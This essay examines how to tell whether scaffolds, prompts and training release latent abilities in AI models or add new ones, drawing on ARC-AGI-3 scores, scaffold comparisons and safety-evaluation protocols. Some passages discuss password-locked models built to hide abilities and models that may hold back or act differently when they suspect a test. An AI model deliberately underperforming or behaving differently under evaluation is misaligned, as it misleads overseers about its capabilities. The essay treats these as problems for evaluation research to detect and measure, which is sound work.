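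It is still hard to say what trying means for a model, but the definition makes the difficulty easier to see, because with people we can usually tell the difference between getting someone to try and teaching them. If a reluctant swimmer swims when offered money, they could already swim, but if they need ten lessons first, they have learned. Telling a model "Think carefully before you answer" resembles offering the money, and giving it a page explaining how to solve this type of problem resembles the lessons. A proponent who claims that a model has a latent ability is claiming that getting it to try would be enough to bring the ability out.

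Whether an ability was released or added can be tested if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as an incentive. Suppose they allow any instruction that would fit a thousand unrelated tasks equally well. If no such instruction works, that is evidence against the claim that the model could do the task "if it tried", even if a page of lessons works afterwards.

### The horse that could count

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans got it wrong.

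Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that people who coax good answers out of language models often steer the models toward those answers, perhaps without meaning to. In Communications of the ACM, he described a person who knows the right solution and keeps prompting the model until it gives that solution. He argued that the model is producing guesses and the person is guiding it, so the credit for the final answer belongs to the person.

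He would ask three questions of anyone who reports an improvement from prompting. Does a person or a program do the prompting? Who certifies that the final answer is correct? Do the prompts add knowledge about the problem, or do they only urge the model to try again and think harder? In the approach he prefers, a separate plan-checking program criticises the model's guesses, certifies the result and gets its share of the credit. He also doubts the common idea that models can correct themselves, since that works only if they are better at checking solutions than at finding them, and he saw no reason to believe they are.

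We can roughly measure how much a checker contributes. If a model gives the right answer nine times in ten, a checker who throws out the bad answers adds almost nothing. But if the right answer comes up once in a thousand attempts, whoever picks it out supplies most of the information needed to find it. That selection is worth about ten bits, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, because 2^10 = 1,024. Similarly, someone can open a three-digit padlock by trying every combination, but we don't say they knew the combination, because the information about which one was right came from the lock.

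The scaffold that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks is mixed evidence that it released an ability rather than adding one. It relied on voting, so no person or outside checker steered it, but its prompts supplied knowledge about the problem by including the strategy. The evidence would have been stronger without the strategy in the prompts, even if models mostly propose the same one themselves.

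Kambhampati's questions can be too strict when checking is a normal part of the job. Programmers routinely run their code and read the error messages, so the messages are part of the task when the ability in question is writing working software with a computer, though not when it is writing correct code at the first attempt.

### Is it still the same model?

Fergusq's objection is simpler: longer context and further post-training make a new model. Kambhampati similarly argues that training a model on planning problems only turns planning into a kind of retrieval from memory, so success afterwards doesn't show that the model can plan.

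If we accept the objection as it stands, we lose most of the best evidence for unhobbling. In METR's tests on GPT-4, nearly all the confirmed improvement came from post-training, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Only the effects of prompts, tools and scaffolds would remain. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, draws the same boundary by describing an agent as a language model plus a harness.

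It is easy to check whether a model's weights changed, but this is a poor test of whether an ability was added or released. Gemini learned to translate a rare language from a dictionary and grammar in its prompt. Its weights stayed the same, yet the dictionary clearly added something. A short burst of training, on the other hand, may only teach a model to answer questions instead of continuing them. How much the change could have taught the model matters more, and researchers have several ways of finding out.

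### Looking for the answer before training

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces, which raises the question of whether the model sometimes produced right answers before this training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

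The trained models were clearly better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given hundreds. Training had made right answers more frequent without making new ones possible, and it had narrowed the range of problems that the models could solve at all. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the base model and stayed within its limits. If that holds generally, this kind of training is a very clear example of releasing abilities rather than adding them.

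In one reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model often gets the right answer by bad reasoning. This matters a great deal when the model gets many attempts. Yue's team used the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue's team had anticipated the objection by reading some of the solutions to the hardest problems, and found valid reasoning for most of them. But when Wen's team counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models.

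By contrast, in another 2025 paper, NVIDIA researchers trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on a wide variety of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many times they sampled it. Whether reinforcement learning releases abilities or adds them therefore seems to depend on how long the training lasts, which makes it hard to put all reinforcement learning in one category.

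The sampling test also has to require that the answer appear well above chance and within a stated number of tries, because a program that types at random will produce any proof given enough attempts. A model that finds the answer once in 500 attempts could pass this test, but Harding and Sharadin's definition requires it to succeed "reliably", so on that definition it seems to lack the capability until training makes the answer common. A proponent can still say that the model could already produce the answer before that training.

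### How little training is enough?

A second test is how much training the add-on took. If a few hundred examples turn a model that fails into one that succeeds, the model probably had part of the skill already. Nathan Lambert relies on this argument in Interconnects, where he compares post-training to a Formula 1 season in which teams keep the same chassis and still get much faster. His own team raised an open model's average evaluation score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pre-training unchanged.

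Lambert's best comparison is in mathematics. One project trained models on up to 14.3 million worked examples, and most of the benefit came early. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems did much better. Lambert takes this as the strongest evidence yet for elicitation. It is evidence, but the two counts aren't directly comparable. In reinforcement learning the model attempts each problem many times and gets feedback on whether each attempt was right, so a few thousand problems can provide much more information than a few thousand examples.

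The size of the skill also matters. An adult can learn a new card game in two minutes, but that doesn't show the game was latent in them. Learning from a few examples is therefore good evidence of release only when the skill is large, like a language or a branch of mathematics. Lambert himself says that post-training can teach new skills, and that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

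### Abilities that researchers hid

Usually nobody can check any of these tests, because nobody knows whether the model already had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. The researchers knew the ability was there because they could type the password and see it. They then tried to recover it without the password.

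A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore full performance. Training a model on one locked skill often unlocked others, including skills with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked even when the researchers could provide only scores, not demonstrations. Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations, which evaluators would lack if a model were hiding an ability they didn't have themselves.

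In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities more thoroughly. They found that prompting could recover the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked for writing code. Someone who believes a model has latent abilities can fairly cite this against anyone who stops looking after trying only prompts.

But these studies also help the sceptic, because hidden abilities tended to come back quickly once somebody trained the model on good examples. If a model still fails after such training, it is much harder to believe that it has the ability. However, the researchers had hidden these abilities with only light extra training, and an ability that a model has never used may be harder to bring out. Evaluators could also give the same demonstrations to a similar model that never had the ability. If that model improves just as much, the demonstrations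 taught the ability rather than releasing it.

### What the add-on contains, and where else it works

Testing a prompt's content is easier, since anyone can read the prompt. "Let's think step by step" contains no mathematics, so any mathematics in the answer must have come from elsewhere. A prompt that explains the trick for each type of question does supply some of the mathematics. For prompts between these extremes, people can delete parts and see which deletions change the results.

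An add-on that removes a general constraint should also help on tasks its designers did not have in mind. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or the tests reused questions. A scaffold that raises the score on only one benchmark invites the same suspicion. Grzankowski and colleagues caution that an isolated failure elsewhere may have its own explanation. The suspicion should therefore grow with the number of unrelated tasks on which the scaffold does not help.

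### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

In 2026 the argument over whether an ability is released or added became a public dispute about scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means matching them on every level. When the test came out in March, the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51%.

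The company Symbolica announced a score of 36% on the first day of ARC-AGI-3, using its own harness. The forum user lairv, in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, relayed the company's view that the harness wasn't specific to the test. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, called the harness "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" in a comment on another of lairv's posts, *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, and told people to read the prompts.

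ARC Prize's organisers worried that people could raise the score by putting their own understanding of the games into a harness, without making the model better at anything else. To show how far this could go, they built as much human knowledge as they could into a "Human Intelligence Harness", which is listed on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April. A general-purpose agent that they adapted to play the games, with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2% in May. The 95.3% should not be counted as a release of latent ability, because the harness supplied so much human knowledge of the games.

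OpenAI made a different complaint after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps back from the public. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the trouble to the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

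Neither setting contains anything about the games, so by the test of content this released an ability rather than adding one. But Sol gained only 25 of the 87 points it was missing. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that leaving out each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

In September the organisers began publishing both kinds of result. Their standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores released on 4 December.

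| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and condensed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | not given |

The table doesn't support the claim in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. If the score had come from the harness, an older model with the same help should have scored about as well. Sol had much the same two advantages and reached 38%, on games that seem to be easier, judging by its own scores on the two sets. Keeping the reasoning helped Astra a great deal because Astra's reasoning was good.

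Firestone's advice about fair comparison helps here. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning gives it an ability they also had. They did not have a code interpreter or a scratch pad. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and models of the guards' patrols. The organisers treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right.

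The standard harness still usefully measures how well a model decides what to write down. Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2%, does this much better than Astra.

Harnesses that prescribe a method are the hardest to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and plan inside it. With unchanged weights, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 95.35%. That score is somewhat inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80 with a higher thinking setting and kept the better result, but most of the gain must be real. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump, from 30% to 100%, for Claude Opus 5 inside an agent system that it describes as general-purpose. Running the system unchanged on tasks unrelated to games would test that description.

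Zeng's harness seems to have released Sol's ability to carry out a method that, on most games, Sol hadn't found alone. The harness's instructions apply to any unfamiliar game, so they don't give away the solution to a particular one. But ARC-AGI-3 was meant in large part to test whether a model would "model the rules, test them, then plan" unprompted. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this without the harness, writing each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and using it to plan its moves. ARC Prize has seen other models do this less precisely. A proponent who had promised only that Sol could carry out the method would have been right, but one who had also promised that Sol would find it alone would have been wrong.

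## What would a testable claim have to say in advance?

A proponent has to write the claim down before anyone runs the test, in enough detail that an opponent could run the test and report a failure. "GPT-5.6 Sol could play these games if its harness kept its reasoning" is a start, but it doesn't specify how well, on which games or at what cost. Eight details matter most, because a proponent can later use any that were left open to explain away a bad result.

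| What to fix beforehand | The excuse it closes off |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | "The newer version can do it." |
| The add-on, and the plain set-up to compare it with | "A different scaffold would have worked." |
| The hours of work and the money allowed | "You gave up too soon." |
| The tasks | "Those tasks weren't typical." |
| The scoring, including what happens to crashed runs | "The marking was unfair." |
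| The predicted gain, with a range | "I only meant that it would help." |
| The result that counts as a refutation | "That's close enough." |
| Who runs the test and publishes the result | "The critics botched it." |

### What goes wrong when the details stay open

A testable claim has to name the scaffold, because one that works well for one model can work poorly for another. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models 39 tasks from CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and recover one of its results. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of them with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, but 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold.

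A proponent who chooses the scaffold after seeing the results can pick whichever one worked, even a different one for each task. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would both score 100% if the scaffold were chosen separately for each task. Some of that perfect score comes from having more attempts. If a model solves 80% of tasks with each of three scaffolds and fails at random, it will solve 99.2% of them at least once.

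The token budget alone can determine whether a model passes a test. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters finished the same software task with each of two scaffolds. It used 17,416 tokens with one and 2,418,828 with the other, 139 times as many. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens, the model would have succeeded with the first scaffold and failed with the second.

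Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fixes most of these details when it runs SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software engineering tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page that documents these runs, lists the tools, the 484 tasks that run reliably, and the token limits for each task. Epoch gives every change to the set-up a version number. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the environment and the limits, then retested key models, and scores rose significantly. Without the version numbers, readers might have attributed that rise to the models.

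The tasks should also be new to the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks had appeared in models' training data. An add-on could then raise the score just by helping a model recall a published fix. New tasks can be faulty too. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts in an earlier CORE-Bench set of 45. A plan should specify how testers will drop faulty tasks, and they should do so without knowing which side each task helps.

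Whoever runs the test must also be free to publish a disappointing result. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it came out. That requirement doesn't make the report wrong, but a sceptic could fairly ask for a test without it.

### Counting a gain in training compute

Predictions are easiest to state in benchmark points, but ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test aren't the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure, compute-equivalent gain, that puts both on one scale.

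Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and p* with the add-on. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model of the same kind that scores p* without the add-on. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. If the gain is five, the add-on improves the score as much as training with five times the compute would. The definition assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible, so that C and C′ are the least compute needed to reach p and p* without the add-on.

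Researchers rarely have a plain model that scores exactly p*, so they estimate C′ from the models they do have. Davidson and colleagues did this for a method that trains a checker of mathematical solutions on every step, rather than only on whether the final answer is right. The method raised the score by 8 points. With the older kind of checker, using about 200 times more training compute had raised the score from 52% to 72%. If 20 points correspond to a factor of 200, then 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or a factor of about 8.

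They sorted add-ons into five kinds and estimated the gains and costs of examples of each.

| Kind of add-on | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
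| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through many attempts and tests its code | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing among answers | A checker picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

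Most of the add-ons in the survey improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and for some the equivalent was more than twenty times. Their one-time cost was typically under 1% of the cost of the original training.

Davidson and colleagues don't put much confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments and took the scores from papers that introduced the add-ons, whose authors may have picked benchmarks that made their methods look good. The unit is also unreliable where extra compute hardly helps. One model was trained further on scientific papers and gave its most common answer to each question. A straight-line estimate put its gain at 1.2 million on MATH and 6 on an easier set of problems, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high. The unit has no meaning for some agent tasks, because no amount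 of training would let a bare model open a web page.

Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment for SaferAI, extended these estimates to study how fast the gains grow over time. They reached only very rough figures and concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well add-ons combine, and on benchmarks directly relevant to dangerous abilities.

### One model, several scaffolds

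Researchers have since published many comparisons of the same model in which only the scaffold changes, and some of the differences are large. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one public scaffold and 33.2% with another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) covers the same benchmark's public leaderboard, where the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points. When developers resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the scores typically differed by 5.4 points, and in one case by 23. There were only five such cases, and some of the scaffolds may have changed in the meantime. Still, a predicted five-point gain is about as large as the noise if each side of the comparison is run only once.

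Other comparisons found small differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each model's pass rate differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, although the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which companies have developed heavily for programming, would raise a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in METR's simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in a METR scaffold that proposes and rates several actions before each step. When METR's researcher resampled the results many times, Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%.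 Neither difference was statistically significant.

The researcher checked two ways the test might have understated the company scaffolds' performance. Claude Code might have run out of tokens, but raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The scoring program had also rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. The search for such faults covered only tasks on which the company scaffolds had done much worse than METR's, so any correction could only help the company scaffolds. That makes the negative result more convincing, but it would have been a serious weakness if the test had found a gain.

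The large and small differences are compatible, because the gap between the best and worst of nine scaffolds mostly measures how much a bad scaffold hurts performance. To show that a model has untapped capability, a proponent needs an add-on that beats a competent scaffold, and METR's result suggests that this is harder than beating a bad one.

The choice of baseline can therefore make an add-on look impressive or useless. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project that records the accuracy and cost of models in different scaffolds. After controlling for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. But their baseline was a single general-purpose scaffold, and they point out that many scaffolds would have looked impressive next to a baseline without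 tools. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing and reading files, a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose a plain model scores 20% on a benchmark, and larger plain models of the same kind gain ten points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A proponent predicts that a new scaffold is worth a tenfold increase, so the model should score 30% with it. If it scores 27% instead, the seven-point gain is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in compute (10^0.7 ≈ 5), half the predicted factor.

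Whether this refutes the prediction depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the testers gave the plain model 200 tasks, of which it solved 40, and gave the model with the scaffold another 200, of which it solved 54. The margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.27 × 0.73/200), or about 8 points. The 95% interval for the rise runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the test rules out neither a ten-point gain nor no gain at all. With 2,000 tasks on each side and the same percentages, the interval runs from about 4.4 to 9.6 points. It excludes both zero and ten, so the scaffold clearly helps, but by less than predicted.

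Testers can get a more precise estimate from 200 tasks by giving the same tasks to the model with and without the scaffold. Suppose the scaffolded model solves 20 tasks that the plain model failed, and fails 6 that the plain model solved. The rise is still seven points, but the interval shrinks to about 2 to 12 points. That is enough to rule out zero gain, but not a tenfold gain.

A cautious proponent may prefer to predict a range, such as a rise of at least eight points. This is harder to refute, because the interval from the 2,000-task test reaches 9.6 and so does not rule out eight. If the measured rise stayed at seven, the testers would need about 14,000 tasks in each condition to rule out eight, and few benchmarks have that many. The two sides could instead agree on a cruder rule that counts any measured rise below eight as a failure. With 2,000 tasks, a scaffold that truly adds ten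 points would fail that rule about 7% of the time, and the proponent would have to accept that risk.

The proponent also has to set the conversion from points to compute before the test. If somebody argues afterward that larger models gain eight points, not ten, per tenfold increase in compute, the interval from the 2,000-task test becomes 3.5 to 16 times the compute, which includes the predicted tenfold gain. A prediction stated in points avoids this problem.

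Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would very probably fail it, and she thinks claims earn support only by passing such tests. If the scaffold is worth seven points, the test with 200 tasks has only about an 11% chance of refuting the promise of ten points, so passing it earns the claim almost no support. The chance rises to about 61% with 2,000 tasks and about 94% with 5,000. Testers can calculate these chances before running a test.

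### Preregistration, bets and joint tests

Scientists in other fields preregister their studies to stop themselves from changing the question after seeing the results. They deposit their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. Most countries require this for clinical trials, where drug companies had an incentive to hide evidence that a drug didn't work.

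Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a similar procedure for AI. They worry that developers report only the benchmarks on which their systems do well. Under their protocol, evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and register a plan before running the tests. They may depart from the plan, but they must explain every departure in the final report. They can also register privately with a review board or another trusted party, which would suit tests of dangerous abilities.

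In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered tests of claims about add-ons. The experiment ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and in the third the model wrote a plan and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

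Starace predicted that the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least ten points for at least one model on the easier questions. The gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. The other predictions were less accurate. Starace expected scaffolds to matter less for stronger models, but on the harder questions Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. The scaffold with three roles beat the simple loop on the harder questions for Anthropic's models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The scaffold that planned first had no advantage on questions that involved reading files.

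The successful prediction was also the easiest to meet. Any one of five models could satisfy it, and the best and worst of three noisy scores almost always differ, even if the scaffolds are equally good.

The list of departures from the plan shows which details are hard to hold fixed. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode because its cost was unpredictable, gave one scaffold different tools from the other two, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. A software fault also spoiled many of Opus's runs in two of the scaffolds. The gap between Opus's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions is 14 points if those runs count as failures and 28 if they are excluded. Starace reports both figures, but a proponent and a sceptic could each have quoted the one they preferred, so a plan needs a rule for crashed runs.

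A bet penalizes whoever turns out to be wrong. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. They didn't specify which models or add-ons could be used, so the bet is about how fast AI will improve, and neither outcome would show what a 2024 model could already do. To bet on a latent ability, the two sides would have to name a model that its developer promises to keep available.

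Opponents can also design a test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. In the dispute over shuffled alphabets, for example, Webb's team could have agreed with Lewis and Mitchell to tell the models the position of every letter, and each side could have written down the score it expected.

### How safety testers conclude that an ability is missing

Failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability can't prove that a model lacks it, but safety testers can decide how hard to try and add a margin for what they may have missed.

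*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a checklist for the effort. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, fix gross faults, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report the attempts that failed as well as the ones that worked. They also consider who might misuse the model. A lone criminal may lack the skill or money to run the elaborate systems that a state can, so evaluators who report that an ability is missing have to say for which users and at what cost.

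METR publishes guidelines for approximating an agent's full potential. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarises research automatically, evaluators first make a basic effort and then check whether further work could easily fix the remaining failures. If many look fixable, they can't yet say that the ability is missing. This happened when METR had early access to OpenAI's o1 models for about ten days. Small changes to the scaffold were still bringing substantial gains, so METR declined to put an upper limit on what the models could do.

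When evaluators conclude that a risk is low, they use more than a list of failures. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR's staff had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or spread copies of itself beyond anyone's control. The new estimate fitted the trend, and they saw no critical change in the model's design, training incentives or means of acting, so they called the model a low-risk improvement. An add-on that raised the same model's time horizon to twenty hours would show that the estimate was wrong.

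The margin allows for add-ons that people invent or apply later. METR's example protocol includes one because a developer may improve a model before the next evaluation, and thieves who stole its weights could improve it too. If a score of 50% on a set of tasks would mean danger, and testers think later add-ons could raise the score by 15 points, the developer should take precautions at 35%.

Developers can get a similar effect by lowering the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 rule that a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Nobody knows how large the margin should be. METR's add-ons raised GPT-4's score by eight points, while OpenAI's post-training had raised it by about 25, so an eight-point margin would be far too small if someone stole the model and could repeat OpenAI's training.

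Models now often write that they may be in a test, which makes it harder to assume that they tried, because they might hold back or behave better than they would elsewhere. Models can also make the opposite mistake and assume a real user is present. A METR researcher saw GPT-5 end automated runs in Codex by offering more help to a user who didn't exist. Evaluators can look for both signs in the records of a model's runs, and UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) begins to analyse such records systematically.

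A plan could have evaluators compare how often the model fails in runs where it mentions a test and in runs where it doesn't, and draw no conclusion if the two rates are far apart. This works only if there are enough runs of both kinds. If the model mentions a test nearly every time, or recognises one without writing that it has, evaluators need another method, such as training it on good demonstrations, which usually restored abilities that researchers had hidden behind passwords.

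Evaluators can state their conclusion as a claim that a single successful team would refute, such as "no team of three, working for two weeks with full access to this model, will get it past 35%".

### Testing the broader claims

A proponent of a specific gain only has to fill in the eight details, but the claim that removable constraints cause most failures also needs a fair list of failures. A proponent and a sceptic could collect everything a model got wrong for its users in one week, draw 200 cases at random, and allow one day and a fixed set of add-ons for each. If the add-ons fix 80 cases, the share is 40%, with an interval from 33% to 47%, so "most" is false for those failures and add-ons. Some failures would disappear anyway, because a model that solves a problem half the time will often succeed on a second try. The testers should therefore rerun every case unchanged as well, and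 count only the difference as the add-ons' effect.

Sorting failures by their apparent cause is easier but less conclusive. Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to sort 56 failed CORE-Bench runs. In 4 of them the fault was arguably outside the model, because a process ran too slowly or the answer was in the wrong format. Another 20 ran out of time on repeated repairs or couldn't install the software they needed. Together these make 24 failures that might be blamed on constraints, or 43%. In 7 more the agent gave up without an answer, and including those raises the total to 31, or 55%. So whether constraints caused most of these failures depends on whether giving up counts as a constraint, and a proponent would have to decide that before counting.

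To test for a broad hidden ability, a proponent has to state what else would be true if the model had it.

| If the model has a broad hidden ability | If add-ons only patch separate skills |
|---|---|
| An add-on with no knowledge of the tasks helps on many unrelated ones | It helps mainly on the tasks its designers had in mind |
| A few examples bring out a large skill | Each skill needs long training of its own |
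| The same add-on helps a weaker model much less | It helps both models about equally |
| Few failures remain after testers remove the listed constraints | Many remain, and defenders name new constraints |

The scaffold comparisons do little to support the proponent's case here, because a scaffold that helped one model sometimes hurt another. Much of the gain in these cases seems to come from matching the scaffold to the model, which could happen whether or not the model has a broad underlying ability.

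A proponent could make the prediction about unrelated tasks precise by naming twenty benchmarks and stating in advance that a scaffold with memory and a computer will add at least ten points on fifteen of them. If it does so on only six, other believers in the hidden ability can still say that the ability could exist without producing these gains. But the proponent predicted the gains, so they have to give up the claim or show by a separate check that something went wrong with the test.

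## Did the forecasts of 2024 come true, and what would that show?

Aschenbrenner left most of those details open in June 2024. Still, *Situational Awareness* contains several checkable forecasts. He also described what failure would look like, with models remaining "merely expert chatbots" and never becoming coworkers.

| What he forecast | When it is due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models will crack GPQA, the set of PhD-level science questions | "The next generation or two" | Came true |
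| Models will think at length before they answer | End of 2027 | Came true |
| Models will use a computer as people do | End of 2027 | True for code and files, less clear for other work |
| Models will have long-term memory | End of 2027 | Partly true |
| 10,000 times more thinking might be worth about 1,000 times more training compute | No date | Plausible, over a limited range |
| Something like a remote worker that a company can "drop in" | End of 2027 | Not due yet |

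His failure outcome hasn't happened, because agents now finish software jobs that take a skilled person hours or days.

### Science questions and long jobs

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best GPQA score was about 60%, which Claude 3 Opus reached using a majority vote over 32 attempts per question. Experts scored about 80% in their own fields. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach that scores the essay, GPT-5 later reached 88.4% without tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.3%. Aschenbrenner never defined "fall" or "generation", but these scores are well above the experts', and GPT-5 is the next number after GPT-4, so he was right on any fair reading. But the forecast had little to do with unhobbling. He made it while discussing the general trend, and it would have come true even if all the improvement had come from bigger base models.

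Long thinking arrived three months after the essay, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. A month later, Anthropic let Claude control a mouse and keyboard. The forecast about memory is harder to judge. Today's scaffolds let a model keep notes and summarise old material, which is enough for a job lasting many hours. But Aschenbrenner hoped for something closer to how a new employee turns experience into skill in the first month, and a file of notes is a poor substitute for that.

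The best evidence on long jobs comes from METR's estimates of models' time horizons. METR (2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, about the most METR's tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

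The estimates are rough. The plausible range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For the rest, it estimated how long people would take.

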